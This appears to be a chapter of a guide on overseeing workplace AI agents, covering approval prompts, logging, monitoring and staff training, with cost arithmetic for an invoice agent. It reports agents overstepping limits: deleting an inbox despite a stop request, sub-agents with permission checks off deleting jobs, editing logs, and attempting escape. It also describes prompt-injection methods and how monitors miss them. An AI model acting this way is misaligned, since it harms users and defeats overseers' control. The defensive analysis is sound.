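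Requiring approval only helps if the action waits for the answer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is only notifying the user. Software outside the model has to enforce the wait, because the model may not follow an instruction to ask. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that some checkpoints exist only because of such an instruction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

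### How carefully people check

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people face too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. Both could raise approval rates, but a high rate doesn't prove either. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those prompts were probably for harmless actions that a perfect reviewer would also have approved.

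Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. Testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but they refused only about 17% even early in a session.

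The 13.6% may understate how many dangerous commands people catch at work, because the testers were in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own reviewer. But even a careful employee who caught three times as many dangerous commands would miss more than half of them.

People did better than Anthropic's testers in Yan's experiment, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Yan described every action in plain language, with the recipient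 or amount, which may partly explain the better result.

Another 44 participants in the same experiment saw only ten actions, because a model had allowed the other eight. The model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 actions. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, although 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone.

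Approvers may also not realise that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. A company therefore learns little by asking its approvers whether they check carefully.

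The same experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved agents' code more often as they gained experience. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last, although the code changes did not get smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust agents more, so this is weaker evidence of carelessness than an experiment with planted faults.

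People who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, so teaching approvers about the dangers may not be enough.

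### Control points and the illusion of oversight

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human control points throughout an agent's work, including live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval for decision-making steps, and auditing and reversal afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. But it asks whether some forms of approval create an "illusion of oversight", because users may click through them passively.

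The Forum posed this as an open question in June 2026. Anthropic's August experiment suggests that the answer is yes for routine coding prompts, but the question remains open for a finance clerk who sees ten unusual payments with the evidence beside them.

The two positions are compatible if a control point means a place where a person has a real chance of noticing a problem. If approval were literally required for every "decision-making step", there would be so many prompts that people would click through them, because an agent makes a decision at almost every turn of its loop. People can also miss problems when they monitor an agent live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent's plan on one side of a screen and its actions on the other, and eight described switching back and forth and often missing actions as a result.

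An approval step that gives only the illusion of control can be worse than none if the company grants wider access because of it. It also puts an employee's name on a decision that nobody really made. The company should therefore judge an approval step by how many bad requests people stop, which it can measure by planting bad requests of its own.

### The cost of checking 250 payments

Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to compare a payment with its order and delivery record. Checking every payment takes 250 × 2 = 500 minutes a day, which is more than one full-time job. Checking the ten riskiest takes 20 minutes. At £30 an hour and 250 working days a year, the costs are:

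| | Every payment | Ten riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Time a day | 500 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost a year | £62,500 | £2,500 |
| Payments left unchecked each day | 0 | 240 |
| Money left unchecked each day | £0 | £800,000, if the ten average £20,000 |

Employing a clerk to check everything would cost the company more than it saved, even if the clerk caught every problem. After the company removed the agent's power to change bank details, the losses that a payment check could prevent came to £37,500 a year: £20,000 from payment errors, £10,000 from split payments and £7,500 from missing goods.

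The clerk is also unlikely to catch every error. The agent makes about 25 payment errors a year in 62,500 payments, so the clerk would see about one bad payment in every 2,500, or one every ten working days. If the clerk caught 13.6% of them, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved in a different kind of work, the company would save about £2,700 a year and spend £62,500. At these costs, checking every payment would lose money even if the clerk caught every error.

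Checking ten payments a day helps only if the company can pick those more likely to contain errors. Ten random payments a day would include about one error a year. If the ranking makes errors ten times as common among the chosen payments, the clerk will see about ten a year and needs to catch four to cover the cost of checking. The other 15 errors, worth about £12,000, will go through unchecked.

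The finance system should rank the payments instead of the agent, because a manipulated agent could put a fraudulent payment eleventh when the clerk checks only the top ten. The system should also add up payments by supplier. Otherwise, each part of a split payment will look too small to check. The clerk sees only payments, so this check would not stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another.

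### Alternatives to approving each action

Fixed rules suit anything the company can define in advance. The finance system can refuse to pay the same invoice number twice, which removes many duplicates without using the clerk's time. But the rules have to decide the outcome without referring it back to a person. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Their "never" rules worked every time they applied. Overall, the share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action. The exact difference is uncertain because part of the group joined after random assignment had ended.

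People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that approving a plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step, such as an extra zero in a payment. Checkpoints during long tasks can help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished 13.54% faster when they confirmed at intermediate points than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The invoice agent's plan hardly changes, so approving it every day would achieve little.

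A second approver doubles the work but probably not the protection. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of bad requests, they would catch about 25% between them. The true figure could be lower, because each may assume that the other has checked. Companies have long required two signatures on large payments, and a second approver still makes sense where one mistake could be ruinous, particularly if that person sees the evidence before learning the first approver's decision. The second approver must also be a person whose identity the system can verify. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted by Global Security Mag, argues that a pop-up, an email or another agent's approval is not good enough.

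Automated review has the best published results for routine actions. It isn't affected by fatigue, and Anthropic's version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Even after improvements, it also missed 7% of the synthetic cases that outside testers used to attack it.

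Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to a method, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

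The response to a reviewer's objection matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every excessive action to a person, and people approved nearly half. Claude Code's reviewer usually blocks the action, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, however, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The person who takes over should see what the reviewer blocked and why. Otherwise, they won't know that the next request follows repeated blocks.

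## Monitoring what the agent does

A clerk now checks about ten of the invoice agent's payments a day. The other 240 payments, and nearly all the agent's emails and notes, go unchecked. Monitoring lets the company find out what went wrong in this unchecked work, ideally while it can still limit the damage. It requires a full record of what the agent did and a way to pick out the small part that a person should review.

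### What to record

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. For the packaging supplier's £3,900 invoice, the log might contain:

| What to record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting user, or the event that started the run | A clerk in accounts asked for the payment | On whose authority did the agent act? |
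| Inputs and their origin | The supplier's email; text from the invoice reader | Which text could have influenced the model? |
| Tool calls, with their full contents | Pay this invoice to the account on file | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Data touched | The supplier's record and one purchase order | What could have leaked? |
| Memory changes | A new note that this supplier bills on Fridays | What might affect later runs? |
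| Privilege changes | A five-minute credential for this invoice | Did the agent gain access it should not have? |
| Messages to other agents | A question to the purchasing agent about delivery | Where could a mistake have spread? |
| Results | The finance system accepted the payment | Did the action succeed? |

The log should include the agent's failed attempts. If the finance system blocks a payment to an unknown account, that may be the first sign that somebody is attacking the agent.

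Every log entry from one run needs the same run number, including those the purchasing agent creates when it answers a question. Otherwise an investigator has to match entries by time, which is difficult when several copies of an agent work at once. The log should also record the versions of the model and its standing instructions. The agencies point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, so an investigator can't count on repeating a run to see what happened.

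### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can destroy evidence, as the update agent did. Each entry should therefore go to a separate log server as soon as the event happens. The agent's credentials should not work on that server, and the people who run the agent should not administer the server. Sending entries once an hour would be simpler but would leave up to an hour of evidence on machines the agent may be able to reach.

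Protecting the log doesn't help with events that were never recorded. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report, describes a case inside Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent created sub-agents that ran with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and its monitoring did not cover the sub-agents. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which people discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this.

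Disabling a control can also remove the evidence that it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the same setting stopped Anthropic's systems from logging what the classifiers flagged. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

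Missing entries should therefore raise a separate alert. Every night, ordinary software can compare the payments in the finance system with the runs in the agent's log. If the finance system shows 250 payments and only 247 match runs in the log, somebody has to explain the other three. The comparison would also expose a thief who used the agent's stolen key directly, because those payments would have no matching runs.

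### Fixed rules

The simplest way to search the log is with fixed rules, each of which raises an alert when a particular event occurs. The best rules cover events that should never happen. The invoice agent has no reason to create a user account or contact the log server, so an alert about either is almost always worth investigating. Rules are also fast enough to check a tool call before it runs, and an engineer can see why one fired.

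Rules about an agent's actions tend to work better than rules about the wording of its inputs. Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, explains why in Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*. A filter may check for common English phrases that attackers use to manipulate a model, but an attacker can write in Japanese or emojis, or hide the text in an image or recording. Stealing money still requires a payment in every case, and a rule can detect that payment.

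Rules miss whatever nobody anticipated. They also do badly at catching harm from a series of permitted actions, such as the invoice agent's contract leak. An agent with ten tools can make 1,000 sequences of three calls, which is too many to write a rule for each.

### Departures from normal behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a record of an actor's normal activity, which software uses to judge whether new activity is unusual. Suppose the invoice agent saves about 20 notes on a typical day and one morning saves 300. No rule forbids this, but a fault or an attack on its memory could have caused it.

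Baselines can catch new kinds of attack and are particularly useful against stolen credentials. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells network security products, argues that a valid login does not guarantee that the activity following it is safe. A thief with the agent's key may look legitimate at first, then reveal the theft by connecting to systems the agent never uses.

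Software that compares an agent's actions with a learned baseline misses harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a false invoice for £4,000 when that is the agent's average payment. It also treats any fault present when it learned the baseline as normal, so it won't flag an agent that has split payments since its first day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker using a trusted agent's identity until an anomaly comes to light.

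The software can also miss gradual changes. If it updates the baseline every month and allows increases of up to 20%, an agent's activity could grow almost ninefold in a year without an alert (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9). The company can avoid this by keeping the original baseline as well and comparing activity against both.

Baselines built for employees fit agents poorly because they rely on signals, such as login time and location, that mean little for software. A login from another country at 3 a.m. is suspicious for an employee, but an agent may run all night in a data centre abroad. Security teams also expect a person's habits to change gradually, whereas an agent's behaviour can change overnight, and in every copy at once, when a supplier upgrades the model or a developer edits the instructions. If an agent uses an employee's login, it also distorts that employee's baseline. The employee appears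 to work around the clock, so a thief who steals the password is harder to notice.

But an agent with a narrow job can be more regular than any person. The invoice agent does much the same thing 400 times a day, so its baseline could be quite precise if the company kept one for each task and model version. Before an upgrade goes live, engineers could run last month's invoices through the new version in a test system and record its normal behaviour. A general office assistant is much harder to monitor this way because its users ask for so many different things that almost nothing looks unusual.

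### Review by another model

In the third kind of detection, another AI model reads the log and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task. It can detect from the meaning of an email that the agent has quoted one supplier's prices to another. A rule would need a list of the confidential prices to catch this, and a baseline would show only one more email of ordinary length.

A reviewing model can also assess a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes overstepped its limits during internal use. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after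 a false alarm.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own system on problems it already knew about and gave no detection rate. Letting the user decide also doesn't work when the user is the attacker, as in the firewall-log scenario, because the attacker would tell the agent to continue. A company should send such alerts to someone else.

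Reviewing models also make mistakes. Any text that manipulated the agent is also in the log, where it may manipulate the reviewer. The reviewer may also lack context, such as whether a clerk really phoned the supplier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its models to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, including what the model may and may not do. The manufacturer could similarly give its reviewer the list of actions permitted for "process an invoice". Monitoring cannot rely on a model's written reasoning alone, because training can accidentally teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

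### A thousand false alarms a year

A detector can be accurate and still produce alerts that are nearly all wrong. The invoice agent makes 100,000 runs a year, one for each email, and attackers target an estimated ten of them. Suppose the company buys a detector that flags 90% of attacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

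The vendor could honestly call this detector 99% accurate, yet more than 99 of every 100 alerts would be false. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, because attacks are so rare. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more here than the share of attacks caught:

| Detector | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
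| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, 0.1% false alarms | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Catches 90%, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The third row is there because making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but usually makes it miss more attacks.

A second check may raise the share of alerts that are true. Suppose another model reviews the 1,009 alerts from the first detector and passes on 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A person would then see about eight true alerts and 50 false ones, so 14% would be true. The gain shrinks if both checks rely on the same evidence.

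These figures also depend on the number of attacks, which is a guess. If 100 emails a year were hostile instead of ten, the first detector would give 90 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be true. A vendor's customer under constant attack may therefore have a much better experience with the product than the manufacturer would.

The 1,009 alerts come to about four per working day. If each takes 15 minutes, a reviewer needs an hour a day, which costs about £7,600 a year at £30 an hour. One person can easily do this, but staying attentive will be harder because a real attack will turn up only about once every 28 working days. If the reviewer recognises half of them, the company catches 45% of attacks rather than the vendor's 90%. Most real alerts will also concern attacks that would have failed anyway. At a 5% success rate, the reviewer would go through about 2,200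 alerts for each attack that would have succeeded.

A company with 100 such agents would get about 400 alerts a day and need 13 or 14 full-time reviewers. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, one or two people could do the work.

Whether the alerts justify their cost depends on what the agent can still do. When it could change bank details, hidden instructions cost the company an estimated £100,000 a year, so a detector that prevented a tenth of that was worth £7,600. Now that it can't, the most obvious remaining harm is a leak of suppliers' prices, which the company put at £5,000 a year, so paying £7,600 to prevent part of it makes little sense. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, reviewing the alerts costs about £800 and pays for itself if it prevents a sixth of the leaks. The company should therefore restrict access before it spends much on detectors.

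False alarms also limit what software can safely block by itself. After the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt agents. If every alert from the first detector halted the invoice agent, the agent would stop about four times a day, almost always because of a false alarm. An attacker could also stop payments by sending emails written to set off the detector.

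Holding only the flagged invoice is much less disruptive than shutting down the whole agent. About four honest suppliers a day would wait a few hours for a clerk to release their payments, a delay most would never notice. Software should shut down the whole agent only on signals that are almost never wrong, such as an attempt to contact the log server. The incident plan should cover what people do after a shutdown.

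### What developers have published

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published details of how they monitor their own agents. They have good reason to watch these agents closely, and they have more access to the models than any customer has.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had concentrated on the training and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a multi-stage monitoring system. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and the whole sequence of events, using progressively more resources.

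The system now covers all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because an unclear alert leads to a pause instead of waiting in a queue. However, these time limits are targets, and the announcement does not report how many alerts there are or how often the limits are met.

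Anthropic's figures say more about coverage. It reviews most internal traffic after the fact, using models that check different shares of different kinds of work. These are the rates according to ai.rud.is, where "extended thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking responses in common agent harnesses | Response only | All |
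| Extended-thinking responses with signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls in common coding harnesses | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic's second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. The manufacturer's first detector would produce about 20 alerts a week for a single invoice agent, so Anthropic's second stage must discard many alerts, or its monitors must be very selective, or both.

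ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that checks 0.2% of calls at random has a 2% chance of checking any call from a ten-call incident. For a 500-call incident the chance is 63%, but the monitor may still see just one harmless-looking fragment. Sampling can fairly estimate how often common problems occur, but it is a poor way to catch a rare, serious one.

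Anthropic admits that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by other companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July happened in April, but the transcript review that found them did not begin until 23 July. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. For its internal evaluations, it has also built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

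Some delays happened because people did not act on what they saw, which better software would not have fixed. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report on the Hugging Face attack that one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May. Nobody escalated it, and the attack came about six weeks later. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives. Those warnings did not concern agents at work, but one would expect this mistake from people who have learned that most alerts are false.

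### The cost of using AI to police AI

Wilson doubts that it is practical for companies to have one AI check everything another does. He told Computer Weekly in 2025 that checking every prompt might double the cost of a system, and that several seconds of checking before each response could make it horribly slow. He prefers to learn an agent's normal behaviour and look for changes. Exabeam sells products that do this, so he has a commercial reason to find checking everything impractical, although cost and delay are real problems.

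OpenAI's experience suggests he overestimated the cost. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot with the kind of work. For an agent whose model costs £10,000 a year to run, monitoring would add £2,000 instead of £10,000. The saving probably comes from monitoring in stages, where a cheap detector reads everything and the expensive models read only what it passes on. A company that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it could use fixed rules or a small model as the first stage.

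The delay from a check matters only when the check has to finish before the agent acts. Even then, a supplier waiting for a payment won't notice a few extra seconds, though a customer in a live chat will.

The main argument for review by a model is that people can't read 100,000 runs a year, and rules and baselines don't capture what an email means. A model can also read the Japanese injection that a filter for English phrases would miss. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. Wilson accepts much of this. He calls AI "absolutely part of the answer" and expects real-time checks to become critical. He objects to checking every prompt at full cost, which OpenAI's staged system largely avoids.

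### Speed, volume and blind spots

An alert helps most if it arrives while the company can still undo the action. OpenAI's two targets allow about an hour between a suspicious event surfacing and a pause. The agent that wiped a start-up's database and the thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases each needed less than four minutes. Ordinary companies take longer than those targets allow. According to Help Net Security, the security chiefs in Trellix's survey estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight.

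The engineer should therefore compare how long each check takes with how long the action stays reversible. If the finance system holds payments for a day, a response that takes 15 hours is just quick enough, provided somebody is working overnight. An email can't be recalled once the agent sends it, so any check for confidential prices has to run before then.

Large logs are a problem mainly because somebody has to read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured. Suppose one run of the invoice agent produces 20,000 tokens of text, or about 15,000 words. A year's log would take up around 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But a person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour for each run, and the company would have to employ more than 50 people to read them all. The company can reduce the volume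 by storing the standing instructions once for each version instead of repeating them in every run, and by deleting the full text long before it deletes the record of actions.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, so deleting text too early can leave them undetected. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic has seen thieves use stolen accounts or keys to attack a customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by looking at many requests over time. Customers whose contracts currently prevent Anthropic from keeping their data may object, especially those in regulated industries.

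FedScoop cites a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into their agents' activity. Even a company that logs its own agent carefully may know nothing about what happens inside the tools the agent uses. The manufacturer's invoice reader belongs to another company, so the manufacturer's log might show only that a PDF went in and text came out. The contract with that company should say which records it keeps and how quickly it must hand them over.

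A model needs monitoring after release even if it was tested beforehand. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it later found in its cyber incidents. It also expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

### Watching the employees behind the agent

A complete log of an agent's activity also records some of what its users do and say. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to hurry because she has a hospital appointment, the log will contain information about her health. If an assistant works for only one employee, a baseline of its behaviour is in effect a baseline of that employee's behaviour. Help Net Security reports that 46% of security chiefs in Trellix's survey named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier.

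Under UK and EU data protection law, an employer needs a lawful reason to monitor staff and should collect no more than that reason requires. It normally has to tell employees what it records, and it must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to seriously threaten their rights. A company that collects logs for security can't simply reuse them to rank clerks by how fast they work. Some countries go further. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents employees, generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

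Much of the monitoring an agent needs does not require anyone's name. If the agent has its own identity, the company can watch its payments, credentials and network connections without reading what the clerk typed. The company can also replace the clerk's name in the log with a code and store the text of requests separately, where an investigator may open it only after an alert and with a colleague's approval.

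This protection makes detection somewhat worse. The clerk's request is often the best evidence of whether she asked for an action, so a reviewing model that can't read it will raise more false alarms or miss more overreach. The loss is small for the invoice agent, because most runs begin with a supplier's email. For a personal assistant that reads an employee's messages all day, a company may have to accept weaker monitoring. If so, it should also give the assistant less access.

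## Training staff about the hazards of AI systems

Monitoring covers only the agents and tools a company knows about. It won't detect a clerk copying a contract into a chatbot on her own phone, and a manager still has to judge whether an agent needs wider access. Several of the manufacturer's other controls also depend on people. One clerk phones suppliers about new bank details, another checks the ten riskiest payments, and an analyst reads the alerts. Training is meant to improve these people's decisions, but evidence from other security training suggests that a general course won't help much. The company should therefore be selective about whom it trains and what it teaches them.

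### What staff tend to get wrong

A language model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones. Martin and Mercer point out that a fluent, confident tone makes people overestimate a model's competence. They add that people may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right, and so miss a rare but damaging falsehood. A clerk could check the invoice agent's payments for days without finding an error. A warning that AI makes mistakes is too vague to help her, and she needs to know which details to check and where, such as by comparing the amount with the purchase order.

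Hidden instructions are harder to teach about because people often can't see them. TechTarget describes an email that Mimecast received with white text on a white background. In that text, the sender assured any AI tool reading the email that it was harmless, then asked the tool to search the inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address. Staff can still learn that when they ask an assistant to summarise a stranger's document, the document may contain instructions to the assistant. They can also report results that don't fit the request, such as a summary that includes an instruction to phone a new number.

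Staff can also make their requests more specific. Asking an agent to "tell me the total and the due date" is safer than asking it to "deal with this". The AutoDojo tests found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets a document decide what the agent should do.

Many employees also put confidential data into AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, a practice often called shadow AI. TechTarget cites a report by the security company Netskope in which 47% of employees used personal AI accounts at work. Another vendor, Harmonic Security, found confidential information in 4.37% of prompts and 22% of uploaded files. Rob Juncker of Mimecast applied these rates to a company of 100 people who each send 20 prompts a day, and estimated that about 80 sensitive prompts and 400 sensitive files would leave the company daily. The file estimate is probably much too high, because it would require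 nearly every prompt to include a file, but even 80 sensitive prompts a day would be a serious leak.

Employees' reasons for using unapproved AI tools suggest that a ban alone would work badly. Some prefer an app they already know, and others have no approved tool to use. The company should provide a good approved tool before it trains anyone to avoid unapproved ones. It also has to tell people the rules. In a survey by KnowBe4, which sells security training, only 18.5% of employees were aware of their employer's AI policy.

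Staff often grant over-broad permissions with a single click, as with the "Allow All" grant at Vercel. They can learn to read the list of permissions and ask why a note-taking tool needs permission to send email. The company can also block over-broad grants centrally, which protects it when an employee clicks without reading.

### An agent that argues for more access

Martin and Mercer give a hypothetical example of an AI system that persuades a systems manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this. If its permissions are narrow, it will regularly be unable to finish a task, and it may ask for whatever would remove the obstacle. An attacker could also put the argument in an email for the agent to repeat.

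An AI agent's request for more access can be hard to refuse because the reason it gives may be true. Suppose an invoice agent reports that it delayed 38 invoices last month because it couldn't check their prices, and asks to read the contracts folder. If the figure is correct and suppliers are complaining, the company has a problem, but that doesn't mean the agent needs permanent access to every contract. The finance system could return just the agreed price for each invoice.

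Two experiments from 2026 give some reason to doubt that managers will reliably recognise a bad request. Yan's participants approved many excessive actions when given only a plain description, and Anthropic's automated reviewer got worse at catching overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment measured how much a well-argued request influences a human manager, but a fluent argument is unlikely to make people stricter.

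AI can also help an outsider persuade staff. TechTarget reports that an employee of the engineering group Arup transferred $25 million to an attacker who used a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation, to pose as the chief financial officer. Ira Winkler, a security executive at Aisle, argues that the payment should still have required approval from the real officer's own account. That check would have worked however convincing the deepfake was.

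Managers should handle an agent's request for access with a procedure that doesn't depend on how good the agent's argument is. The manager looks up which of the agent's actions the company's systems refused, then asks for the smallest permission that would have allowed them. A colleague who hasn't read the agent's message decides whether to grant the permission, which expires after a trial.

### An exercise for each group

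The five groups make different decisions, so they need different training. The exercises below are based on the manufacturer's own work and use invented data in a test system. The pass marks are matters of judgement.

| Group | What they must learn | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Check important facts at the source; keep confidential data out of unapproved tools; report odd results | Use the approved assistant to summarise three files. One summary contains a wrong total, one includes a strange instruction, and the third file is too sensitive for the tool | Corrects the total, reports the instruction without following it, and never uploads the third file |
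| Approvers | Compare each request with independent records; look for related requests | Review 40 payments, including a duplicate, a split payment, one for missing goods and one with an extra zero | Stops all four and holds no more than two of the 36 good payments |
| Developers who connect tools | Grant only what the task needs; treat everything a tool returns as untrusted | Connect a contract-reading tool that asks for access to the whole mailbox | The agent completes five sample tasks, and a tester who controls its input can't make it read or send anything else |
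| Security analysts | Trace an action to its cause; find everything else the same cause affected | Start from one suspicious payment in a log of 200 runs | Within an hour, finds the email responsible and every later note and payment that depended on it |
| Managers | Judge access by evidence; name an owner; accept responsibility for the remaining risk | Answer a persuasive request from an agent for permanent access to all contracts | Checks the refused actions, grants no more than they require, and sets an owner and an expiry date |

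The approvers' exercise limits how many good payments a clerk may hold, because otherwise she could pass by rejecting everything. It also contains far more bad payments than she would meet at work. Passing shows that she can recognise a bad payment when she expects one, but not that she will still be checking carefully after she has seen 2,000 good ones. The company has to test that separately by planting an occasional bad request among her normal work.

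The developers' exercise tests what they build, because a developer who can define least privilege may still accept the tool's default settings when a deadline is close.

### What official bodies ask for

CISA published its revised *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the guide's AI section warns of insiders who might poison training data, alter a model or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems, and of outsiders who use AI-written phishing messages or deepfakes to deceive employees. CISA advises organisations to train employees on AI use, secure their tools, classify sensitive data and review the agreements governing use of these systems.

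Infosecurity Magazine describes the AI material more narrowly, as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive. It is repeating CISA's own description of the update, which may have left out the rest. Neither account mentions training staff to supervise agents, so a company that follows the guide would still need its own exercises for approvers and developers.

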